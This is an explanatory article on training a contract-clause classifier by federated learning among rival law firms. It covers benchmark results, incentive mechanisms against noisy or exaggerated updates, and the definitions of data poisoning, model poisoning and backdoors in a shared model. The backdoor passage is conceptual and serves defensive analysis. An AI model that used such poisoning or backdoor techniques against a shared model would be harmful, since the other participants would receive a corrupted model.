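# Poisoning and contributor checks in federated learning between rival legal organisations

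## Training one model across rival law firms without pooling files

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold separately and do not want to hand over. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The coordinator combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it back to the organisations. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit explains in *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023) that this differs from ordinary training because participants send model updates and the data never leaves the organisation.

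Because the coordinator cannot see the firms' files, it cannot check whether their data is any good. A participant may send a harmful update because its records are poor or because it wants the shared model to fail, and in either case the coordinator receives only a long list of numbers. Law firms that compete for the same clients have to take deliberate sabotage seriously, but their duties of confidentiality prevent the coordinator from inspecting the files.

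Most of the evidence on this problem comes from experiments on images, phone keyboards and medical or financial records, with a little from court documents. None comes from a working federation of law firms, so claims about law firms are usually inferences from these experiments.

### One round of training

Suppose seven commercial law firms form a consortium. They are hypothetical, but they will serve as the example from here on. They want a model that reads a contract clause and names its type: limitation of liability, indemnity, change of control, governing law and so on. Each firm has several thousand clauses that its own lawyers have labelled. A coordinator, perhaps a software vendor or a company that the seven own jointly, runs the training in rounds:

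1. The coordinator sends the current shared model to all seven firms.
2. Each firm runs the model over its own labelled clauses, measures the error, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. It may go through its clauses once or several times.
3. Each firm subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is the firm's update, and the firm sends it to the coordinator.
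4. The coordinator averages the seven updates, adds the average to the shared model, and starts the next round.

Some systems skip the subtraction and send the whole retrained model at step 3, which has the same effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds for most tasks in *FEDLEGAL*, a set of federated learning tests built on Chinese court documents. Each participant went through its data once per round.

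The usual rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. If firm *k* trains on *n*ₖ clauses and returns the retrained parameters *W*ₖ, the new shared model in round *t* is

$$W^{t}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,W_k^{t},\qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Because the weights *n*ₖ/*n* add up to one, the same rule in terms of updates, with Δₖ for the difference between what firm *k* returns and what it received, is

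$$W^{t}=W^{t-1}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^{t}.$$

A firm with twice the data gets twice the weight. That is sensible if every firm reports *n*ₖ truthfully, but the coordinator never sees the clauses, so it can't check the count. Suppose each of the seven firms has 5,000 clauses, and so a seventh of the weight. If one of them claims 30,000, the total becomes 60,000 and that firm gets half the weight without changing its data or its update. A firm could also raise its count without lying outright. If it has used the same governing-law clause in 400 leases, it might count that clause 400 times, and it isn't obvious that this is wrong.

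The example consortium therefore gives every firm the same weight, one seventh, regardless of how much data it reports. A firm can't gain influence by misreporting its count, though it could by obtaining a second membership. Equal weighting makes the model somewhat less accurate when firms differ in size, because a firm with 500 clauses influences it as much as a firm with 50,000.

Equal weights do not limit what a firm puts into its update. If six firms each return a change of +0.02 for some parameter and the seventh returns −0.12, the changes cancel out and the parameter stays the same.

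### Seven firms are not a million phones

Much of the research on federated learning focuses on phones, a setting known as cross-device. A federation of a few institutions is called cross-silo. Gao, Naseri and colleagues (2026) set up both kinds in *Flower Hub*, a platform for comparing federated learning methods. In their test on malicious web addresses, the coordinator drew 10 of 100 simulated clients for each round. In their legal test, all five clients took part in every round.

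The seven firms have names, addresses and regulators, and they can sign a contract before the first round. A coordinator training a model across phones doesn't know who the owners are, so it can't sue them, and it hears from any given phone only rarely. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a similarly small federation, though its members are not rivals. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a prototype language model by averaging their weights, after executives at the three laboratories set out the terms for data management and weight transfer in a memorandum of understanding.

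Some problems that worry researchers also matter less for law firms. Zhang and colleagues call it unacceptable that a participant had to upload about 6 gigabytes in total before the shared model reached a decent score at predicting prison terms. That may be too much for a phone on a mobile contract, but a law firm would hardly notice it.

A malicious participant has more influence in a small federation. If seven law firms are weighted equally, each has 14.3% of the weight in every round. To get the same share of a federation of a million equally weighted phones, an attacker would need to control about 143,000 of them. Some defences assume that bad participants are a tiny minority, which is false here even with one bad firm, and two would have 28.6% of the weight.

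### Why firms would join, and why they might stay out

Law firms have reason to join federated training because they cannot pool client files, and a single firm may not have enough labelled examples of its own. On the second point, *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which models that each data owner had adapted alone did up to 7% worse than a federated one on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Because MMLU tests general knowledge, this is weak evidence about how well the models would handle legal clauses.

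Zhang and colleagues trained models across 36 Chinese courts to predict the legal category of a civil case from its claims, then reduced the amount of data at each court. They tested each court's model on cases from that court. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Share of the data in use | Each court trains alone | Federated averaging |
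|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4 | 72.4 |
| 50% | 56.9 | 79.5 |
| 100% | 88.0 | 87.5 |

Federation adds 28 points when a tenth of the data is used, but makes no difference or slightly lowers the result when all of it is used. Applying this finding from courts to law firms is an inference. If it holds, the small members of a consortium gain a lot, while the largest gains little on its own kind of work even though its data provides much of the benefit.

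Large firms seem to have reached a similar view without the experiment. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis has committed $500 million over three or four years to its own AI, and that firms taking this approach expect their internal data to distinguish them once everyone can buy the same software. *Law Firms Seek Bespoke Differences in Legal AI* (2026), Goodwin's notice of a Financial Times article, says the firm announced in August 2026 that it would spend about $25 million a year on buying and developing AI. Los Angeles Times' *AI shakes up big law, threatening the billable hour* (2026) describes large firms that develop AI products to license to clients. A firm with that plan has an obvious reason not to improve a model that six competitors will also own. Alma Asay, chief innovation officer at Crowell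 & Moring, asked Bloomberg's reporter what sets a firm apart if all its AI runs on a tool that anyone can get. The same concern applies, in milder form, to a consortium's model.

Other firms build on tools they can buy. Polsinelli has rolled out Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and a ChatGPT subscription, and is developing custom capabilities around them. It isn't trying to compete with the big technology companies. "We're not a tech shop," its chief operating officer told Bloomberg. A firm that uses a vendor's model isn't exposed to rivals' updates and doesn't have to negotiate with six managing partners. The consortium's model would have to be clearly better to justify the trouble, and that is far from certain for a task as routine as naming clauses.

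### What tests on legal data have found

*FEDLEGAL* was, as far as Zhang and colleagues knew, the first work to apply federated learning to legal text. They built five tasks from anonymised judgments released by China's Supreme Court and used them to train a Chinese language model from the RoBERTa family, small by today's standards. They used a sixth dataset, of 80 invented examples, to test whether an attacker could rebuild private details from a model update, and found that this was possible to a worrying extent.

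Data is heterogeneous when its distribution differs between participants. Most earlier benchmarks simulated this by randomly splitting one large dataset among imaginary participants, usually with draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces uneven shares. Zhang and colleagues instead used divisions that already existed in the documents. In four tasks, each participant is the courts of one city. In the fifth, where a model identifies what the plaintiff and defendant disagree about, each participant is one category of case. The researchers ran federated averaging on both the natural and the artificial divisions, and compared it with each participant training alone and with training on the pooled data.

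| Task | Documents or examples | Participants | Alone | Federated, natural division | Federated, artificial division | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a civil case | 199,284 | 36 | 61.5 | 81.6 | 84.4–86.5 | 86.7 |
| Length of a prison term | 59,431 | 24 | 52.7 | 65.0 | 72.7–73.4 | 75.7 |
| Crime-related facts in a text | 2,282 | 10 | 67.6 | 85.0 | 84.6–85.3 | 86.5 |
| Relations between those facts | 5,923 | 10 | 62.8 | 82.6 | 84.3–85.6 | 90.0 |
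| Points in dispute | 4,866 | 15 | 16.2 | 35.5 | 41.0–43.0 | 79.6 |

All scores are on a test set that covers every participant. They are F1 scores except for prison terms, where the score measures how close the prediction was to the actual term.

On every task, federated training scores higher than training alone but lower than training on pooled data. The paper's main claim is that natural divisions of the data are harder than artificial ones, and the results support this for four of the five tasks. Zhang and colleagues overstate the claim in one passage by extending it to all the tasks, since the natural score for the crime-related facts falls within the range of the artificial ones. The effect is largest where the categories are rare. When every category of civil case counts equally, however few cases it has, the average score is 19.3 for the natural division, at least 33.6 for the artificial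 ones and 39.9 for pooled data.

In the last row of the table, each participant is a case category. This task most resembles a group of specialised firms, since Zhang and colleagues remark that law firms usually specialise in one or a handful of categories. Federation did worst on this task, scoring 44 points below pooling. When they tested the models on each participant's own kind of case, the models trained alone scored 60.4 on average and the shared model scored 45.9. A method called Ditto, which trains a personal model for each participant alongside the shared one, raised the score to 66.2. The loss is therefore avoidable, but a firm that receives only the shared model may be better off training alone.

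These results are from 2023, on court documents, and a current model would presumably score higher on all of them. Later work hasn't settled whether the gaps would close, partly because datasets with real divisions between clients remain scarce. *FedJudge* (2023) used three legal clients with different material: court opinions, legal consultations and legal reasoning questions. The most recent legal benchmark, from Gao and colleagues, has 83,600 examples in English and uses a language model of 3 billion parameters. The clients train and exchange only adapters, which are small parts added to the model. Each of the five clients holds a different existing dataset. Flower Labs' *Federated Legal LLM Fine-Tuning with Flower and LoRA*, the runnable version, lists their tasks: classifying contract provisions, choosing the holding of a case, spotting unfair terms of service, classifying US Supreme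 Court cases by issue, and drawing inferences from contracts. The first is almost the same as the seven-firm consortium's task, but no two clients share a task, so they differ from one another more than seven firms that all label clauses would.

Research outside law still uses artificial divisions of data. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) divides medical exam questions among five imaginary institutions so that the institutions differ in how often the correct option is A, B, C or D, which is not how real hospitals differ.

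The seven firms would probably fall somewhere between these set-ups. They'd share one task and one list of labels, but a finance practice sees clauses that an employment practice never does, and lawyers in London and New York may not agree on what to call an indemnity. An unusual update could therefore come from either an honest firm with unusual work or a saboteur.

### Terms for bad updates and for the firms that send them

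Data poisoning means corrupting the examples or labels that a participant uses to compute its update. The simplest version is label flipping, in which a firm might, for example, relabel its indemnities as warranties and then follow the training rules exactly. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested label flipping on images.

Model poisoning means altering the update itself before sending it, so a firm can do it even if there is nothing wrong with the clauses it trained on. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced the term and argued that model poisoning gives an attacker more power than bad training data does, because a participant in federated learning directly influences the shared model.

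A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The clause model might work perfectly except that it labels a cap on liability as boilerplate when the clause contains some odd but harmless phrase. It is clearer to treat a backdoor as a result, which an attacker can achieve through either the data or the update, but usage varies. *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, lists poisoning and backdoors as two types of attack. Attacks that have no such target and only make the model worse are called untargeted attacks.

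Participating firms fall into four kinds, and the first two mean well. An honest participant trains on its real clauses, follows the rules, and sends the result. A careless participant intends to do the same but makes mistakes, such as sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the other, which matches labels to the wrong clauses. A rational participant breaks the rules only when doing so serves its own interest. It might skip an expensive relabelling exercise that nobody would check, but it would not sabotage a model it means to use itself.

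A Byzantine participant can send anything, including the worst possible update. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Designers plan for Byzantine participants, though the term hardly describes any real law firm, because a defence that survives the worst update should also survive honest data errors, and they don't have to guess at anyone's motives. But guarding against the worst case can reduce the model's accuracy unnecessarily if the firms are merely self-interested.

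### The state of adoption in law

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a federation in which competing law firms train a shared model, though one could exist privately. Competing drug companies have done it, so rivalry alone does not make it impossible. A search for a law firm federation mostly turns up marketing, such as Edwards's (2026) blog article *Federated Learning for Law Firms*, which argues for the idea, and the occasional student project. ISTE NITK's *Federated Learning for Privacy-Focused NLP* outlines one such project, still in progress, to detect risky clauses without centralising contracts.

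The nearest precedent is a nine-week trial in Britain. Legal Futures' *Multi-party data access project is “legal sector world first”* reports that two rival City firms, Ashurst and Norton Rose Fulbright, joined Vodafone and the Solicitors Regulation Authority to analyse 46 software contracts on a platform from the company RegulAItion. An algorithm looked for liability clauses in each participant's documents, showed the findings to that participant, and let it choose which to release to a joint report. The participants kept control of their documents, but the article describes no shared model that learned from them, and Innovate UK KTN's *RegulAItion* accurately calls the platform "federated analytics". The participants also used sample or redacted documents. The reported success rate of 87% is the share of documents the algorithm could analyse, about 40 of the 46, and the article gives no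 figure for how often it identified clauses correctly.

Two other British projects each involved only one law firm. Ashurst said the consortium behind RegulAItion's platform included Ashurst itself, the Financial Conduct Authority, two banks, an accounting practice and two universities. A £1.5 million grant for research on access to confidential data went to a group in the name of the legal software company Genie AI. The University of Oxford lists the group as Barclays, the law firm Withers, Imperial College London and Oxford itself.

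There seem to be no published poisoning experiments on federated legal data. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) attacked federated models using Chinese legal data, but to extract private text from them. Gao and colleagues compare six ways of combining updates, all chosen to make training converge well on uneven data, not to resist a malicious participant. Zhang and colleagues considered poisoning but left it out, arguing that "it is impractical to have malicious court participants" when official courts train a model together. That is a reasonable assumption for courts, which don't compete for clients as law firms do. They added that their naturally uneven data would be suitable for studying resistance to such attacks, but nobody seems to have used it for that yet.

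## Why a rival might send a false update, and payments that remove the motive

A law firm that trains a model with its competitors wants the model to be accurate, but it may also want its competitors' models to be bad. In the seven-firm consortium, a firm would benefit from keeping a good model and leaving the other six with a poor one, at least if clients notice the difference.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) modelled this temptation as a mathematical game in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* and worked out which payments would remove it. They assumed that participants are rational and cheat only when they benefit from it. All the results in this section come from proofs and from simulations on non-legal data, so applying them to law firms is an inference.

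### A game in which rivals' errors are worth something

In the simplest version, the firms estimate a single number instead of training a model, for example the average cap on liability in software contracts. Each firm calculates the average from the contracts in its own files and sends it to a coordinator, which averages the firms' figures and sends back the result. This happens only once. Federated averaging does much the same thing to every parameter of a model.

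Firm *i* receives the reward

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{error}_j-\lambda_i\,\text{error}_i ,$$

where *N* is the number of firms and the error is the expected squared distance between a firm's final estimate and the truth. The reward rises when rivals are wrong and falls when the firm itself is wrong. The weight λ sets the balance: a firm with λ = 10 mostly wants a good estimate, while a firm with λ = 0.1 mostly wants its rivals to have a bad one.

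Each firm chooses how much random noise to add to its message and how far to trust the pooled average that comes back, giving weight β to its own data and 1 − β to the average. Before weighting the two, it subtracts its own noise from the average, since it knows exactly what it added. The other firms don't know what that noise was and can't remove it, so a firm that cheats makes its rivals' estimates less accurate without harming its own.

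Dorner and colleagues point out that adding noise, up to a certain size, amounts to leaving out a random part of one's data. A law firm that computes its average from a random fifth of its contracts sends a noisier message, and if anyone asks, it can say that it took a sample.

Suppose five firms have data from the same distribution, and a firm working alone would have an error of 1. If all five are honest and trust the average, each has an error of 0.2. Now one firm adds noise with a variance of 25 to its update. Averaging over five firms divides the noise by 5 and its variance by 25, so the other four get an extra error of 1, for a total of 1.2, which is worse than working alone. The noisy firm subtracts its own noise and stays at 0.2.

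### Why the noise has no natural limit

The four victims can defend themselves by relying more on their own data. If they expect noise with a variance of 25, their best choice is a β of 0.56, which reduces their error to 0.64. That is three times the error they would have if everyone were honest, but still lower than if they worked alone.

The sender can respond by adding more noise. At a variance of 2,500, the best β and the victims' error are both 0.99. The best β never reaches exactly 1, because even a very noisy average contains a little information, so the sender can always do slightly more damage by adding more noise.

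A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. This game has no equilibrium with finite manipulation, because a firm can always do better by adding more noise. As the noise grows without limit, the pooled average becomes worthless and the firms are back to using their own files.

The proof assumes that firms can send any number, however absurd, but an implausible figure, such as an average liability cap of minus four billion pounds, would attract attention. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues limit the variance of the noise and find that every firm then adds as much as the limit allows. With five firms, each ends up with an error of 0.33 if the limit is 1, the same size as the error in a firm's own data, and 0.87 if the limit is 25. A tight limit on how far an update can deviate preserves most of the benefit without any payments, which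 is one argument for robust aggregation.

### Charging firms for distance from the average

The payment scheme works as a fine. The coordinator charges each firm *C* times the squared distance between its message and the average message, then gives the money to the other firms in equal shares. Firm *i* pays

$$p_i=C\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2 ,$$

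where *m*ᵢ is its message and *m̄* is the average. The idea comes from peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people who rate things online according to how well their ratings predict other people's. Because of the second term, the coordinator neither makes nor loses money, and honest firms with similar data pay nothing on average.

The firm that adds noise with a variance of 25 shifts the average by a fifth of that noise, so its message ends up four-fifths of the noise away from the average. Its expected fine is *C* × 16/25 × 25, or 16*C*. The noise also leaves each of the other four firms a fifth of the noise away from the average, which costs each of them *C*. The sender receives a quarter of each of those four fines, or *C* in total, so it pays 15*C* net. Its gain was a rise of 1 in its rivals' error, so cheating loses money if *C* is greater than 1/15.

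The fine and the gain both grow in proportion to the variance, so the same threshold deters any amount of noise. For *N* firms it is

$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1},$$

which comes to 1/35 for the seven-firm consortium. Above the threshold, it is an equilibrium for every firm to be honest and to trust the average fully. The theorem also guarantees that joining beats working alone if the others join honestly and λ is greater than *N*/(*N* − 1)², or 5/16 for five firms. Dishonest equilibria exist as well, but Dorner and colleagues think that firms would find them hard to coordinate on.

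This result is much better than any possible against Byzantine participants. If they make up a fixed share of the federation, some error remains however many honest participants join. With payments, the error returns to what full cooperation would give, because every cheat in the game responds to money.

### Tests on handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues then trained two neural networks, although their proofs don't apply to such models. One was trained to recognise handwritten characters, using 817,851 examples from the FeMNIST dataset, with each of the 3,597 writers acting as a participant. The other was trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen participants sent updates. A third of participants added noise to their updates. These participants gained nothing from an accurate model and earned more the higher the shared model's final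 loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are.

| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in loss from noise | 0.042 (noise level 9) | 0.079 (noise level 5) |
| *C* used for the row below | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total fine that 90% of honest participants stay under | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With a large enough *C*, the cheating participants did best by adding almost no noise. On FeMNIST, a *C* of 0.00005 was enough to make noise level 9 unprofitable.

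The fines on honest participants look less reassuring for text than for handwriting. On FeMNIST, nine in ten honest writers paid less than a seventh of the damage that the noise could do, but on Twitter one honest participant in ten paid more than two-fifths of it. The FeMNIST damage figure is somewhat uncertain, because above noise level 6 at least one of the ten runs regularly broke down numerically.

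They also tried replacing the average with the median, which ignores extreme values. Noise then did less harm, but the cheats could make up for this by adding more noise. The fine still deterred them.

### Worse models instead of fines

Some firms won't agree to pay their competitors. For them, Dorner and colleagues propose that the coordinator send a noisier result to any firm whose message was far from the average. The variance of the extra noise is *C* times that distance squared, so a firm that cheats gets a less accurate result and no money changes hands.

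The original theorem for this scheme was wrong. An attempt to use a language model to formalise the paper in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, revealed that the theorem lacked an assumption. A firm could set β to 1, which means ignoring whatever the coordinator sends back and using only its own data. Extra noise can't hurt such a firm, so it can send unlimited noise and ruin everyone else's estimate while its own error stays at 1.

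The corrected theorem assumes that every firm keeps β below a certain cap. Raising *C* moves the cap as close to 1 as anyone likes, so the scheme can work for any firm that is committed to getting at least a small improvement out of the federation. But honest messages also differ from the average, and a higher *C* therefore means noisier models for honest firms. For the five firms, with λ = 1, the formulas give:

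| *C* | Highest β that the theorem allows | Error of an honest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1/15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Honest pooling without the scheme gives 0.2 and working alone gives 1, so nearly closing the loophole uses up nearly all the benefit of federating. The new assumption also rules out a realistic kind of firm. In the Chinese court experiments, federation did not help courts that had all their data. A large law firm in that position could ignore the shared model and concentrate on spoiling it.

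### What an honest specialist would pay

One problem with the version that uses money is that the theorem assumes a firm values cash and its rivals' errors on the same scale. Suppose a firm gains £10 million in work won from its rivals for each unit of their error. Then *C* must be more than £667,000 per unit of squared distance. The coordinator cannot know whether the firm's figure is £10 million or £1 million, and the firm has no reason to disclose it.

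The proof for training over many rounds is also narrower than the one for a single round. It covers only random noise, and each firm must fix the amount for every round before training starts. It does not cover a firm that watches the model and then chooses when to interfere, or one that pushes the model in a chosen direction, as planting a backdoor requires. The sender's clean copy is also harder to keep, because noise from early rounds changes the model on which everybody computes later updates. The sender can remove only the noise it added in the last round.

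For law firms, though, the most serious assumption is that the data is similar. Dorner and colleagues allow firms' data to differ by chance, but they assume that no firm can predict that its own will be unusual, and law firms can predict this. Suppose that four of the five firms have the same kind of contracts and the fifth is a shipping specialist, whose honest average is 5 units away from theirs. Its average is 4 units from the overall average, so it pays 16*C* and gets *C* back. Its net payment is 15*C*, the same as the saboteur paid on average for its noise.

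At the threshold price above, the specialist would owe £10 million for reporting honestly on shipping contracts, and the four generalists would split the money. If the specialist's average were only 1 unit away, it would still owe £400,000. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that participants with unusual data may decide not to join, even though their data can be what would improve the model most. They recommend keeping *C* as low as possible and using the scheme only where participants' data plausibly come from a common distribution.

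A firm could also be fined for protecting its clients with differential privacy, which adds random noise to an update so that nobody can work out from it whether a particular document was in the training data. The scheme penalises this noise like any other. The coordinator must also see each firm's update separately to measure its distance from the average, but secure aggregation is designed to prevent the coordinator from seeing individual updates. The scheme has not been proven to withstand collusion. Dorner and colleagues expect it to hold against small coalitions, but a large one, which may well mean two firms out of five, can pull the average towards its own updates and so reduce its fines.

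### Pulling the model towards one's own files

A firm whose data differs from its rivals' has a reason to exaggerate its updates, even if it wishes them no harm. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which four clients choose one number *x* together, and each client's loss grows with the squared distance between *x* and the value that suits its data. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client's loss grows three times as fast as the others'. Honest training settles on *x* = 1.25. If the first client triples its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce its loss), training settles on 0.94, which is closer to that client's value of 0.

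The first client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88. The second and fourth clients also gain, because the new value happens to be closer to theirs. The third client's loss rises from 3.69 to 5.39, enough to raise the average loss. In the consortium, a finance practice that triples its updates might improve the model for itself and two firms with similar work but make it much worse for the employment lawyers. The three firms that gained would have no reason to complain.

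Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate how much a participant gains from this in general. When *N* participants estimate a mean and one multiplies its gradients by *a*, its squared error eventually falls to (*N*/(*a* + *N* − 1))² of what it would otherwise be. If one of seven firms tripled its gradients, its squared error would fall to about 60% of that level.

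*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021) identifies participants with untypical data and relatively many examples as the most likely to send a false update and the most likely to leave. In law, such a participant would be a large specialist firm, the kind of member whose departure would harm the consortium's model most.

Chakarov and colleagues also propose a payment that the coordinator shares out among the firms, but they base it on the size of a firm's update rather than its distance from the average. Each firm pays *C* times the difference between the squared size of its own update and the average squared size of the others' updates. If everyone else is truthful, a firm's best update is then close to the truth. They tested this on FeMNIST, the tweets and the text of Shakespeare, with three clients, one of which scaled up its updates. On FeMNIST and Shakespeare,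 exaggerating was profitable without the payment and led to a loss with it. On the tweets, there was little to gain from exaggerating even without the payment. The payment also worked with federated averaging and with the median.

An honest specialist firm probably does no better here. If the shared model has mostly learned other firms' clauses, it will make larger errors on the specialist's, so the specialist's honest updates will be larger. Chakarov and colleagues prove an upper bound on a firm's total payment, and that bound grows as the clients' data diverges.

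Chen and Wang object that both earlier schemes leave a small gain from cheating in every round, so the total gain grows without limit as training continues. Their scheme keeps the total finite and needs no coordinator. Participants exchange models directly, and in any pair of neighbours, the one whose parameters change direction more abruptly pays the other. Seven law firms using this scheme would have to show their individual models to rivals. Chen and Wang also acknowledge that it doesn't work against a real saboteur. A malicious participant that always sends tiny updates may even collect money from the honest ones.

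### Letting the others do the labelling

Labelling clauses takes lawyers' time, and a firm gets the shared model whether it has labelled 5,000 clauses or 50. Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, show why a selfish firm would then do less. A firm that trains alone on *m* examples has a total loss of

$$\frac{K}{m}+c\,m ,$$

where the first term is the model's error, with a constant *K* that depends on the training problem, and *c* is the cost of one example. The best choice is *m*\* = √(*K*/*c*). In a federation where the others already supply *M* examples, the error becomes *K*/(*m* + *M*) and the best choice drops to *m*\* − *M*, or to zero if *M* is larger than *m*\*.

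Suppose each of the seven firms would label 5,000 clauses if working alone. If the other six supply 5,000 between them, it is in the seventh's interest to supply none. If all seven reason this way, they will label 5,000 clauses in total instead of 35,000. Their shared model will be no better than one any of them could have built alone, although they will have shared the labelling work.

FACT, the mechanism in the paper, adds a penalty that makes *m*\* the best choice again. Firms agree to the penalty when they join. But a firm can avoid it by overstating its cost per example, because the coordinator then expects fewer examples from that firm. FACT therefore also collects a fee from every firm and pays the money out through a competition in which each firm does best by reporting its true cost. In Bornstein and colleagues' experiments, FACT reduced participants' losses more than fourfold.

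The conditions are strict. All participants draw their data from the same distribution, nobody colludes, nobody sends malicious updates, and nobody knows the others' costs or even how costs are distributed. The last condition is doubtful for commercial law firms, which tend to know what their competitors pay junior lawyers. Someone also has to count the examples each firm actually used, which the coordinator can't see.

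Several newer mechanisms reward good data more directly. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards participants for submitting datasets. A participant does best by submitting its real data, and a larger dataset always increases its expected reward. The scheme requires a prior, which is an agreed starting belief about what the data might look like. It also requires participants to hand over their datasets, so it can't be used for client files.

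In *Incentivizing Data Collaboration*, participants report only how good their data is. A participant gets the result if its reported quality passes a threshold set for that participant, and pays a price that depends on how relevant the others' data is to the task. Participants who can improve their data at a cost work harder when the others do, which is the opposite of free-riding. The paper's full solution covers estimating the mean of normally distributed data, and the platform aims to make money as well as to get an accurate estimate. A coordinator that the firms own jointly would have less reason to seek a profit.

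*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) fits the consortium better. It uses peer prediction on questions that every participant can answer, such as the label of an example in a public test set, or whether a given parameter should go up or down. The firms could build the test set from published contracts and keep their own files out of it. The proofs assume that participants care only about expected payment, not risk, that they either make an effort or don't, and that the questions are interchangeable. The last assumption is again the weak one, because a shipping firm and an employment firm wouldn't find the same clauses equally easy. A coordinator could also pay firms by how much their updates improve the model, but then it would have to measure the improvement.

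### When a better model lowers revenue

Firms can also leave. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, study two firms that sell their models' predictions. Every customer would take the better model at the same price, but customers differ in how much they'll pay for quality. If the better firm's model has quality *q*ₕ, the weaker firm's has quality *q*ₗ, and both set their best prices, their revenues are

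$$U_h=\frac{4q_h^2(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2},\qquad U_l=\frac{q_h q_l(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}.$$

Both contain the gap *q*ₕ − *q*ₗ. If the firms share everything and end up with the same model, the gap is zero and so are both revenues, because each firm keeps undercutting the other until the price reaches nothing. Putting some invented qualities into the formulas shows what happens in between:

| | Better firm's quality | Weaker firm's quality | Better firm's revenue | Weaker firm's revenue |
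|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.131 | 0.016 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.158 | 0.018 |
| Both share, with a limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Both share everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker firm gains by helping its rival and getting nothing back, because a wider gap in quality reduces price competition. Its revenue rises with its own quality until that quality reaches four-sevenths of the rival's, and then falls.

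Werner and colleagues designed a training procedure that aims for the outcome in the third row. In each round, the weaker firm can improve only until further gains would reduce the better firm's revenue, so neither firm has a reason to leave. In a test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 examples per firm, both firms' revenues rose. But the procedure assumes that the firms exchange information honestly, and a firm that wants to protect its lead can stay and send noise.

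The prediction that revenue will fall to zero is unrealistic for law firms, because clients pay them for advice and few would choose a firm for its clause labels. It is more realistic for firms that plan to license their AI products, since they would be selling rival models at competing prices.

How much sharing data hurts a firm depends heavily on whether the firms compete on price. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) leaves out price and assumes that customers go where the predictions are better. Under these assumptions, competitors can always find a way to share data that benefits them all. In a hotel-recommendation dataset, the gains were largest when the task was hard or the firms had similar amounts of data. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023), which does model competition over prices and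 quantities, also finds that harder tasks favour sharing, and that a firm benefits from sharing only with a competitor that has enough data. Neither result supports sharing in a consortium of unequal firms whose task is as routine as naming clauses.

The contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues recommend gives all the data to the largest firm and just enough to each smaller firm to keep its relative market share the same. If two firms start with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, and the pooled data would give 0.9, the larger firm gets 0.9 and the smaller one gets 0.675. Neither gains by understating how much data it has. The proof assumes that all the data comes from one distribution and that a trusted party holds copies of it. A federation's coordinator holds no data, but it could imitate the contract by sending less accurate models to smaller firms. The smaller firms have the most reason to join,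 but they would then stay proportionally as far behind the largest as they were before.

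## How one firm's update can corrupt the shared model

The coordinator averages the firms' updates and sends the result to all of them, so a bad update reaches the other firms whether its sender is careless or hostile. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a detector cannot tell updates corrupted by an attacker from updates corrupted by a system failure.

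In the examples below, the seven firms also want their model to rate each clause as low, medium or high risk. The experiments used images, social media posts, shopping records and phone sensors, so applying their results to legal text is an inference.

### Honest mistakes

Scattered labelling errors do less harm than consistent ones. If trainees mislabel one clause in twenty at random, the errors push the model in many directions and partly cancel out. But when everyone at a firm follows guidance to file indemnities under warranties, the resulting errors all push the model in the same direction.

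Duplicated templates can turn one labelling error into thousands. If 2,000 of a firm's 5,000 clauses are copies of one bank's standard indemnity, and the lawyer who labelled the template picked the wrong type, 40% of the firm's training examples are wrong. Even if the label is correct, the model may learn to recognise that bank's wording instead of indemnities in general. If copies of the template are also in the test set, the model will score better than it should.

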